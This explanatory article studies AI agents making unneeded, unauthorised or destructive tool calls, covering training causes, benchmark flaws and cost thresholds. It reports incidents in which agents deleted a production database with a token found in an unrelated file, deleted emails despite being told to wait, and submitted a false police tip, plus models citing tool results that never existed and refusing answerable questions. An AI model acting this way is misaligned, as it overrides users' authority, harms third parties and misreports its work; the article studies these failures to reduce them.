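# When AI agents call tools or take actions outside the situations they were trained for

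## What a tool call is and when it is out of place

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers can connect it to tools, which are software that can look things up, send messages, move money or delete files. A model that uses tools to work through a task is called an agent. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its arguments. The harness is the software around the model that provides the model's tools, runs its calls and returns the results.

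Agents sometimes look up a fact they already had, pick a tool that cannot do what the user asked, or send a payment that nobody approved. A tool call is misplaced if the request did not need it, if no offered tool could fulfill the request, or if the user had not authorized it.

### From a request to an action

An agent that answers an online shop's customers might have a harness that offers two functions. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the order's contents, price and delivery status. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and refunds that amount to the customer's card. The harness puts each function's name, plain-language description and list of parameters in the model's input. Since the model has little other information about the functions, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new hire.

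A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. The model responds with a line such as `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}`. This line is only a string of characters, so nothing has happened outside the model yet. A parser in the harness recognizes the string as a call, and the harness runs the function on the shop's database. It adds the result (one kettle, $30, delivered on Tuesday) to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now writes prose, offering to return $30 to her card. She agrees, the model writes a call to `issue_refund`, and the harness runs it, issuing the refund. The harness then runs the model once more, and the model writes a message telling her that the money has been refunded.

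*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools by their effect on the world. A pure tool only computes, a read tool looks at data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The rule for destructive tools is to propose the action and wait for the user to confirm, which is why the agent proposes a refund before issuing it. The last chance to stop a call is between when it is written and when it is executed, and any check placed there, whether a rule, a person or a second model, is called a gate.

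### How models learn to call

Most tool-calling models learn to call tools through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations that contain the right calls and train the model to make those calls more probable. If *x* is the conversation so far and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ are the tokens (word fragments) of the model's correct next turn, training lowers the loss −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁). Kovalenko and Redchych compute this loss only on the assistant's turns, so the model learns to write calls and replies without learning to imitate customers and databases.

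Training examples of tool calls have come from several sources. *Toolformer* (2023) had a model insert calls into its own training text and kept the ones that made the following words easier to predict. Later collections use synthetic examples. For example, *APIGen* (2024) generates requests with matching calls and keeps those that pass checks on format, execution and meaning.

Reinforcement learning does not need a written-out answer. The model attempts tasks in a working harness, a program scores each attempt, for instance by checking whether the right refund went through, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. The harness therefore determines what experience the model can learn from. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on coding problems and changed only the parser. Over 150 training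 steps, the harness executed 10 calls when the parser did not match the model's way of writing calls and 16,844 when it did, although the matching parser did not lead to more solved problems on a held-out test. A score for task success alone also does not penalize wasted calls if the task still succeeds.

Suppose every example in a supervised training set offers tools and answers with a call. At the start of each answer, the model either opens a call or begins ordinary prose. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that it opens a call on request *x*. Each example adds −log *q*(*x*) to the loss. An example without a call would add −log(1 − *q*(*x*)), but the set has none, so the loss is lowest when *q*(*x*) equals 1 for every request. The model can learn from such data which function to pick and how to fill in its arguments, but it can learn to always make a call without using the request, because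 every example contains one.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) observed that most public training sets contain many examples of calling a tool and considerably fewer of not calling one. *Hammer* (2024) reports that as fine-tuning on a large set of calls made small models better at executing functions, they became worse at noticing when no function fitted. The usual fix is to take a request, delete the correct function from its tool list, and change the target answer to no call or a short explanation.

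Another difficulty is that the tools available in use may differ from those in training. Ross and colleagues describe a customer-service model that is asked about tomorrow's weather. If it saw a weather function in training, it may write a call to that function even though the harness doesn't provide one.

### Four choices, and how a call can be the wrong one

At each turn, an agent can answer from what it knows, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or decline by saying that the offered tools cannot do what was asked. Anthropic illustrates the first three with a user who wants to know whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might answer from general knowledge, call a weather tool, or ask where the user is. If the user needs today's forecast and the agent has no weather tool, it should decline.

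The shop's agent can make an out-of-place call in several ways. In the simplest case, none of its tools fits the request. For example, a customer asks it to change the name on her account, but its tools can only look up and refund orders.

Near-miss requests, which share a subject with an offered tool that cannot fulfil them, are harder to spot. For example, a customer with a cracked kettle asks for a replacement, and the agent refunds her. The words "cracked", "order" and "kettle" all suggest the refund function, and only its description shows that it pays out money and ships nothing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports an error analysis of three fine-tuned models, each given 240 requests for which it should have called no tool. In every error, the offered tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. One model, asked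 to find out about traffic laws in Texas, called a function named `lawsuit_search`.

A tool call is redundant when the tool suits the request but the model could have answered correctly without it. For example, a customer asks again what their kettle cost, and the agent fetches order 4417 a second time even though the price is already in the conversation.

A tool call is also out of place when the request leaves out information the agent needs. Suppose a customer who has bought two pairs of headphones asks for a refund on "the headphones", and the agent picks one. The tool is suitable and the request will eventually need a call, but she never authorized a refund on that order, so the agent should ask first. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the example of a user who orders shares without naming the stock. A reckless model guesses the ticker, and in real trading nobody can take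 back the resulting order.

Finally, an agent can have the right tool and all the values the call needs but lack the authority to make it. An agent's authority is the set of actions the user has allowed it to take, either in words or through settings. For example, a customer asks whether order 4417 would qualify for a refund if she sent the kettle back. An agent that issues the refund exceeds its authority, because she only asked about the policy.

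The opposite error is the missed call, where a request needs a call and the model makes none. The model may tell the customer that it has no way to give refunds, or that her refund is on its way when it hasn't called anything. The second is arguably worse, since she will stop asking. Evaluations of any remedy for misplaced calls have to count missed calls too, because a model can avoid every misplaced call by never calling a tool.

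### Counting both errors

The false-call rate is the share of requests needing no tool call on which the model makes one anyway. The missed-call rate is the share of requests needing a call on which it makes none. Irrelevance detection is a narrower measure than either, the share of requests with no suitable tool on which the model makes no call. Some invented numbers for 200 requests to the shop's agent show how the three measures can differ.

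| What the request called for | Model called | Model did not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No call, because no offered tool was suitable | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| No call yet, because the answer was known, a value was missing or the user had not allowed the action | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The missed-call rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-call rate is 30 out of 100 (12 + 18), or 30%. Irrelevance detection is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The 18 calls in the bottom row do not affect irrelevance detection, so an agent could score perfectly on it while guessing order numbers and issuing refunds that customers had only asked about.

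Some researchers report both rates because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) reports the share of each type of request that a model gets right rather than wrong, as "call recall" and "respond recall". Liu and Han average two such shares, using pairs of requests that are identical except that one lacks a value or function the model needs. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. On 223 pairs in which the action would change something, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the highest of the seven models tested.

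### How the Berkeley leaderboard tests for irrelevance

Much of the evidence on misplaced calls comes from one benchmark. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, describes it as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Each item pairs a request with a list of functions. For single requests, BFCL breaks the model's call into its parts (an abstract syntax tree) and compares the function name and arguments with a reference. Because it doesn't run the functions, it can easily test thousands of them. The current version, BFCL v4, has "non-live" items written by experts, "live" items contributed by users, longer conversations in simulated systems, and tasks involving web search and memory.

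In BFCL's irrelevance items, none of the functions fits the request, and the correct response is to call none. In the first item, the user asks for the area of a triangle, and the only function calculates body mass index. In another, the user asks for the ingredients of lasagna, and the function looks up flight times. Ross and colleagues object that such mismatches are often too easy to notice, and they built *When2Call* around requests from the same domain as the tool. Their criticism is fair for much of the set, but some BFCL items are near misses. In one, the user asks for the root of a linear equation, and the function solves quadratic equations. In another, the user asks how much energy it takes to warm three kilograms of water by four degrees, and the function calculates heat from a substance's specific heat. A model could reasonably supply the specific heat of water and call the function,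 but BFCL would mark the call wrong.

The test also has relevance items, in which at least one function fits and the model should make some call. According to the documentation of EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, a third-party version of the test, these items do not count towards the final score, while the "hallucination" part, which includes the irrelevance items, makes up 10% of it. A model that never called a function could earn that 10% in full, though it would lose heavily on the rest of the test. The irrelevance score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model makes calls when it should.

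The more serious flaw is that a response can be marked correct just because it contains no valid tool call. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says a model passes an irrelevance item if it explains why no function applies or simply responds without a call. The scorer in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, modelled on BFCL v4, marks these items correct "when no tool call is parsed". It therefore passes a reply that clearly declines or correctly answers from memory, but also an invented weather forecast, an empty reply and a call that can't be parsed because a bracket is missing.

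The last of these is a real possibility, because every BFCL score depends on a parser. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that the test either searches the model's raw text for calls or relies on the server running the model to extract them into a dedicated field. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on BFCL's simple Python items with two adapters. An adapter combines the template that shows the model how to write calls with the parser that reads them. The model scored 0.00 with one adapter and 0.96 with the other. Under the failing adapter, 166 of 200 responses to the first requests in two BFCL categories contained a call in the JSON form that BFCL looks for, but the server had extracted none of them.

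Those items required calls, so the fault produced a zero that somebody could investigate. On irrelevance items, the same fault would produce a perfect score, and the misplaced calls would start running once someone installed a parser that could read them. An irrelevance score is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's call accuracy under the same adapter.

Some benchmarks score more strictly. *FunctionChat-Bench* (2024), a test of tool use in Korean dialogues, fails a model that makes no call but wrongly claims that it can do the task or has done it. *When2Call* has the model choose among the four behaviours. All of its questions need a tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

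BFCL's longer conversations leave a similar gap. In two of their four categories, the test withholds a function or a value for one turn, and the model is supposed to ask for what is missing, according to the task definition. Liu and Han found that the scorer skips that turn, so it doesn't penalize a model for guessing there. An early version checked the turn, but the maintainers removed the check eight days later and chose to assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. The simulated user follows a fixed script and cannot answer questions. If the model asks again on the next turn, when it is supposed to make a call, it fails the whole item.

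## How often models call tools that a task does not need

Published rates of unneeded tool calls range from zero to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences between models, but the same model can also make almost no unneeded calls on one test and many on another, depending on which tools the researchers offered and what they told the model about using them.

### Requests that no offered tool fits

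Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on BFCL's widely used irrelevance items, where no available function fits the request. Their paper, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, also counts redundant calls as overuse, but these items measure only irrelevant ones. Leading models averaged 80.2% irrelevance detection, so they called a function on about one in five of these requests. Open-weight models averaged 62.5%, so they called one on more than a third. The leading models in the paper include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which now have successors. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models call irrelevant tools to make up for gaps in their reasoning, but these counts can't show whether that is the cause.

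The newest scores are for small open models. BFCL v4 has 240 expert-written irrelevance items and 884 contributed by users, according to EvalScope. In October 2026 Kovalenko and Redchych reported that Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, correctly made no call on 88.8% of the first set and 81.1% of the second. Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.2% and 73.4%. Falcon3-3B scored only 34.6% on the expert-written items, though it is nearly twice as large as Qwen3-1.7B. Oddly, Qwen3-4B beat the average of the leading models. Perhaps the two teams ran the test differently, or the score has little to do with general ability.

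A fourth model in the same study, Phi-4-mini, scored 100% on irrelevance detection. It also scored zero in every category that requires a call, because BFCL's decoder could not find a call in any of its answers. Kovalenko and Redchych then ran the same answers through a more lenient decoder, which accepted calls written as ordinary code or without the expected tags. The irrelevance detection score dropped to 87.5%, because about one in eight of the answers first marked correct did contain a call.

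Fine-tuned models can do well on these items. The error analysis in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports 17, 11 and 6 wrong calls on the 240 expert-written items (7.1%, 4.6% and 2.5%) for models fine-tuned on three different datasets. The choice of training data evidently affects the error rate, but these figures don't show whether fine-tuning improved any of the three models.

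The test's difficulty depends on how closely the wrong tool resembles the right one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, isolated this effect with pairs of similar tools. For example, one function might check whether a game is on sale in Nintendo's store, while the other does the same for PlayStation. Both take a game title and a region. Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the model has only the Nintendo function. The title and region fit the function's parameters, but it checks Nintendo's store instead of PlayStation's.

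Liu and colleagues built 5,050 such cases and ran them on five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with tools at random, no model tried to call the tool more than 0.16% of the time. With the look-alike tools, the rates ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. When they added more details to the requests and matching parameters to the tools, up to four of each, the highest rate reached 90.4%.

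Shared subject matter does not fully explain the wrong calls. Liu and colleagues also replaced one of the tool's parameters with another for which the request gave no value, keeping the tool's name and purpose the same. Wrong calls fell by 58% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool-8B, a model fine-tuned for tool use. Both models apparently treated having a value for every parameter as a reason to call the tool.

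Liu and colleagues checked only whether the token that opens a tool call was the model's most probable first token, without letting the model write out an answer. They also switched off Qwen3's optional step-by-step reasoning for the main results. Their work still helps explain other scores. Qwen3-4B went wrong on at most 0.16% of the random pairs, 11.2% of BFCL's expert-written items, and at least 10.5% of the look-alikes. These rates suggest that Ross and colleagues are right that easy mismatches make a model look better than it is. Because BFCL mixes easy mismatches with near misses, its average is hard to apply to an agent whose tools all concern one business.

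### Questions that need no tool at all

In the tests so far, the right tool was missing. A model may also have tools that it should not call because it can answer the question from memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require the model to look something up. The other 250 are control tasks, which ask for common knowledge such as the meaning of a term or how a mechanism works. Each field has nine tools, and the model can call them on every task, including the controls.

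Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 called a tool on at most 1.61% of the control tasks, and 12 of those made no unneeded calls at all. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter version called a tool on 77.73% of the control tasks and the 8-billion version on 98.39%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B are close in size to the two Llamas and made no unneeded calls, so size cannot explain the difference. Soni attributes it to the model family and its training, but the test can't show which part of the training is responsible.

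The low rates probably make the 17 models look more selective about tool calls than they are. Soni's system prompt had a section on when not to call a tool, which listed typical openings of conceptual questions, such as "what is X", and told the model to answer these from its own knowledge. The control tasks therefore measure whether a model can follow a clear rule about questions that are easy to recognize. A developer who leaves out such a rule should expect more unneeded calls. The Llama models called tools despite the instruction, which makes their result look worse.

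The 17 restrained models had more trouble with the opposite error. On the 750 tasks that needed a tool, they failed to make the right call between 11.8% and 28.5% of the time, even though the prompt told them to look up specific values. These failures include calls to the wrong tool as well as missed calls, because the language models that helped grade the answers put both in the same category. Llama 3.1 8B also failed in this way on 20.6% of the tasks, even though it called tools often.

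### Answers lost without a call

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied how an unneeded tool affects the answer. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool per subject. In a weather pair, the first question might be what the current weather is in Paris, which requires the weather tool. The second might be which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. A model should be able to answer this without the tool, which could not provide the answer anyway.

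Six models answered each second question under three conditions: with no tool, with the subject's tool available, and with the tool available after the model had just used it on the first question. The wording stayed the same, and the models were not told to use or avoid the tool. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer as right or wrong. Because each model had first answered the question without a tool, Paturi and colleagues could distinguish a lack of knowledge from an effect of the tool.

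The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% with the unneeded tool available. The last column of the table gives the results after Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction to the system prompt.

| Model | Correct with no tool (%) | Correct with unneeded tool (%) | Called the unneeded tool (%) | Correct with unneeded tool and added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
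| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

The rows are ordered by how often each model called the tool, which does not reliably predict how many questions it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the second-fewest unneeded calls but gave the fewest correct answers. It called the tool in 39 of its 500 trials and got 383 wrong, so at least 344 of the wrong answers came without any call. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool twice as often and got every question right, so its calls only wasted time and money. Of the five models that got questions wrong, only Llama 3.3 70B made enough unneeded calls to account for all of its wrong answers.

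The same calculation for all six models gives at least 507 wrong answers without a call, out of 1,095. One of them concerned the anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind speed. Flash-Lite identified the instrument correctly when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool as defining which requests it should answer, and declined all others.

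A test that only counts calls would mark that reply as a success. On these 500 questions, Flash-Lite would score 92.2% for not calling the tool, even though it failed to answer about three-quarters of them. BFCL's irrelevance items have the same problem because they pass any reply without a readable call. To detect the harm, a test needs to grade the answer as well as the call, and to include the same question without the tool for comparison.

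Counting calls can mislead in another way. Soni left two models out of the main comparison because neither made a clean call on the tasks that needed one. Yet some of their answers cited a tool as the source of plausible values that no tool had returned. The software that reads the calls may partly explain why one of the two models had no clean calls.

In Paturi and colleagues' test, models lost the most accuracy when the tool was most closely related to the question. The median model correctly answered 37% of questions about indefinite integrals, where the tool computes definite integrals, and 91% of questions about units of measurement, where the tool converts units. In every subject, at least one model got all 50 questions right, so the loss was avoidable.

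Having just used the tool made all six models less likely to call it again when they didn't need it. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of unneeded calls, for example, fell from 76.0% to 53.0%. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool first appeared, but lost 232 others that they had previously got right.

The added four-sentence instruction told the models that tools are optional, that tools do not limit what they may answer, and that they should answer directly if the tool does not suit the question. It raised the share of correct answers across the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%, which recovered about 70% of the loss. This is good evidence that the models could still answer the questions correctly but had misinterpreted the tool's presence.

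The instruction helped some models and hurt others on questions that did need the tool. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and Flash-Lite's rose from 78.8% to 95.8%. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool less often (72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%) and lost almost five points of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly nine points while calling the tool as often as before, so something other than missed calls caused the drop.

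Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, offered only one tool at a time, and used a grader from the same family as three of the models. These weaknesses make small differences between models doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain a 76-point drop. A bigger concern is that the results may not extend to other set-ups. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast called an unneeded tool in 16.0% of Paturi's trials, while its reasoning version did so on 0.4% of Soni's control tasks. Soni's explicit rule about conceptual questions may account for much of that gap. Results for the Llama family are more consistent, with Llama 3.3 70B's rate in Paturi's test within two points of Llama 3.1 70B's in Soni's.

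### Before and after fine-tuning

Soni, Paturi and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all compare finished models with one another. Such comparisons can show that Llama models call tools more freely than Qwen models, but not whether fine-tuning for tool use made either family worse, because the families differ in many other ways. Finding that out requires testing the same model before and after fine-tuning, which few studies do.

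After Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned two small models to use office tools, irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% to 75.0% in Qwen3-4B and from 81.2% to 35.4% in Qwen3-1.7B.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a larger change after reinforcement learning. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that only that tool could serve, then withheld it. The model had no tools in one condition and a single irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it could not help. A language model acting as judge counted an error if the tested model misused the irrelevant tool or made up a tool.

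Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made an error on 34.8% of requests that came with no tool and 54.7% of those that came with an irrelevant tool. After reinforcement learning on tool tasks, these error rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. Over the same training, its accuracy at using tools in a set of BFCL's longer conversations rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so that score alone would have made the training look successful.

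Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning that the training encouraged. When they repeated the training without having the model reason in writing before each call, errors rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. But this version also learned less. Its average reward on the training task's validation set rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned, so it may have made fewer errors partly because the training changed it less. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison without training, in which switching on Qwen3-8B's optional reasoning raised its errors with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. This suggests that Liu and colleagues' results, which they obtained with reasoning off, did not arise simply because that setting weakened the models.

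The untrained model with the 54.7% figure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made no unneeded calls on Soni's control tasks. The two kinds of request allow different responses. A model can answer a conceptual question instead of making a call, but if it is asked for today's weather and has no weather tool, it can only admit that it can't help. A model that handles the first kind of request well may handle the second badly. Errors in the condition with no tools are a special case, because the harness has no tool to run and the harm comes from the made-up result.

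### From test rates to agents in use

None of these studies measured an agent in public use. Their false-call rates can't simply be applied to such agents, because the rates depend on which no-tool requests the researchers chose, and operators of real agents don't control how many of those requests they receive.

The share of a model's calls that are unneeded depends on the mix of requests it gets. Let *s* be the share of requests that need no tool, *f* the rate at which the model calls one anyway, and *c* the rate at which it calls a tool when it should. The unneeded share of its calls is then *sf* / (*sf* + (1 − *s*)*c*). In Paturi and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an *f* of 26.0% and a *c* of 98.2%. At those rates, about 21% of its calls would be unneeded if half of its requests needed no tool. The share would be about 3% if one request in ten needed no tool, and about 70% if nine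 in ten needed none. The same model could therefore make a much larger share of unneeded calls as a general assistant than in a shop's refund queue.

Users also may not object to every call that a test counts as unneeded. *OverAct* (2026) checked this for agents that did more than the user had asked. Annotators reviewed 100 episodes with at least one call beyond the minimum that the task required, and judged whether they would have wanted the extra action if the request had been theirs. They rated 71.2% of the extra calls as unwanted, 17.0% as neutral and 11.8% as wanted. The sample included only episodes with extra calls, so these figures don't show how common such calls are. The annotators objected most often when the request was precise and least often when it was vague, so a strict count probably overstates the problem most for users who leave the details to the agent.

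## Why the same error matters more when the action has consequences

A false-call rate counts a needless web search and a needless refund equally. To judge whether a rate is acceptable, a developer also has to know how much harm a wrong call does and how much a correct one helps.

### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose an agent is considering a call, and let *p* be the probability that the call is warranted, given everything the agent has seen. Compared with doing nothing, a warranted call brings a benefit *B* and an unwarranted one a cost *C*. The expected gain from calling is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only when

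*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *C* equals *B*, the agent should act whenever the call is more likely than not to be warranted, but if *C* is 99 times *B*, it should act only if it is at least 99% sure the call is warranted. The dollar values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Benefit if warranted (*B*) | Cost if unwarranted (*C*) | Act only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | $0.20 | $0.01 | 5% |
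| Email a customer | $5 | $20 | 80% |
| Freeze a bank account | $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
| Place a medical order | $1,000 | $99,000 | 99% |

A needless search wastes a cent, while a wrong medical order could injure a patient. Although a wrong account freeze costs 25 times as much as a wrong email, the freeze has a lower threshold because a justified one stops a large theft. This result depends on the numbers, and the threshold for a freeze would rise to 83% if locking a customer out of her account did $5,000 of damage.

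An agent can often ask the user before acting. Suppose asking costs *k* and the user always answers correctly. Then asking is better than acting without asking if (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *k*, and better than doing nothing if *pB* is greater than *k*. If a minute of the user's time costs $1, the agent should never ask about a search. It should ask about the email whenever *p* is between 20% and 95%, and about the freeze whenever *p* is between 0.1% and 99.8%.

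### Rare triggers and large numbers

The rule needs a value for *p*, which is easily confused with a detector's accuracy. Suppose a bank's agent reads customer conversations and freezes an account when it detects a theft in progress. One conversation in 10,000 warrants a freeze. The agent catches 99% of those and wrongly freezes the account in 0.1% of the rest.

Out of a million conversations, 100 warrant a freeze, and the trigger catches 99 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so only about 9% of its freezes are right, far below the 33% threshold. At the table's values, the bank gains $99,000 from the right freezes and loses about $500,000 from the wrong ones, so it would do better without the trigger. The same trigger would be accurate enough to start a web search, for which the threshold is 5%.

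Catching every theft would barely help, since it would add only one correct freeze, so the bank has to reduce the wrong ones. For 33% of freezes to be correct, the trigger could fire wrongly on no more than about one in 5,000 ordinary conversations. If the trigger placed medical orders instead, and warranted cases were just as rare, the 99% threshold would allow one wrong order in a million conversations.

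Current tests are far too small to measure low error rates. A model that makes a wrong call on 0.1% of requests has a 79% chance of a perfect score on BFCL's 240 expert-written irrelevance items, and even one that errs on 1% has a 9% chance.

At high volume, even a low error rate produces many errors. If an agent handles a million requests a day that need no tool call, a 0.1% false-call rate produces 1,000 wrong calls a day. These would cost $10 in total if they were web searches, but if they were account freezes, they would cost $500,000 and lock a thousand people out of their money.

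### Three incidents from 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send the command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

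Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the source of the token, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The two accounts differ on the loss, mainly because Crane wrote his earlier. About 30 hours after the deletion, he believed that three months of reservations were gone. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In the meantime, by Crane's account, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars.

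When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Several headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it, so the text is weak evidence of what led to the call. If the agent did guess, it needed to be at least 99.95% sure that the deletion would affect only staging, using invented figures of $50 for the time a successful fix would save and $100,000 for the loss of the database.

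Before the February incident, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, then deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The size of the loss is uncertain. A speaker at the conference Ahmed covered said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only that it "attempted to delete" emails.

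Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the large inbox triggered context compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces part of it with a shorter version, which can leave out an instruction. Yue also said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Whatever the cause, weeks of good behavior on the small inbox did not predict what the agent would do on the large one.

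The third user, University of Chicago law professor William Baude, reported that when he asked Claude to renumber pages, it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* adds that the files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. The agent attributed the deletion to its own "carelessness". Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this explains little about why the error happened.

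These three incidents show that agents sometimes destroy data when the user has asked for something harmless or told them to wait. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without trouble. All three became known because the person affected wrote about it publicly, and people whose files survive have little reason to do that.

### What makes a wrong call costly

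The PocketOS deletion shows how much the harm from a mistaken call depends on whether someone can undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, Abdelwahab explains, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. If undoing the deletion costs $100 instead of the $100,000 assumed earlier, the threshold falls from 99.95% to 67%. A service can therefore reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes without changing the model. This works for stored data, but much less well for an email that somebody has already read.

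Wrong calls can also harm people who never agreed to use the agent. In July, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On July 18, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site contained no description. The model had instructions never to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report on the test, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

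The AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide did little damage because the website's spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). If it had got through, it might have sent detectives after a false lead and given the victim's family false hope. A user who considers only how such an action affects her will set the threshold for taking it too low, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

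Late discovery made the case worse. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Time matters for deletions too, since a 48-hour undo window helps only users who notice the deletion within 48 hours.

Finally, an agent can repeat a mistake faster than a person can react. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that a developer, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, said the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim is hard to check, but at that rate, about 470 files a second, a user who needs ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose some 4,700 files. Someone deleting files by hand would probably notice the mistake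 after the first few. For an agent that can act in a loop, *C* should therefore cover everything it could do before somebody stops it.

### Whether models take more care when they can act

By the rule above, a model should need more certainty to transfer money than to discuss a transfer. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did worse when they could act. Both models received requests to transfer money in a simulated bank, whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum into several transfers.

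Each model received the same prompts and rules in three conditions: with no tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden transfers go through, and with the same tool in an environment that blocked them. With 50 prompts in each of five categories, this made 1,500 runs. The table shows how often the models gave advice that broke the rules without tools, and how often they made or attempted a forbidden transfer with them.

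| Request | Llama, advice without tools (%) | Llama, transfers with tools (%) | Mistral, advice without tools (%) | Mistral, transfers with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
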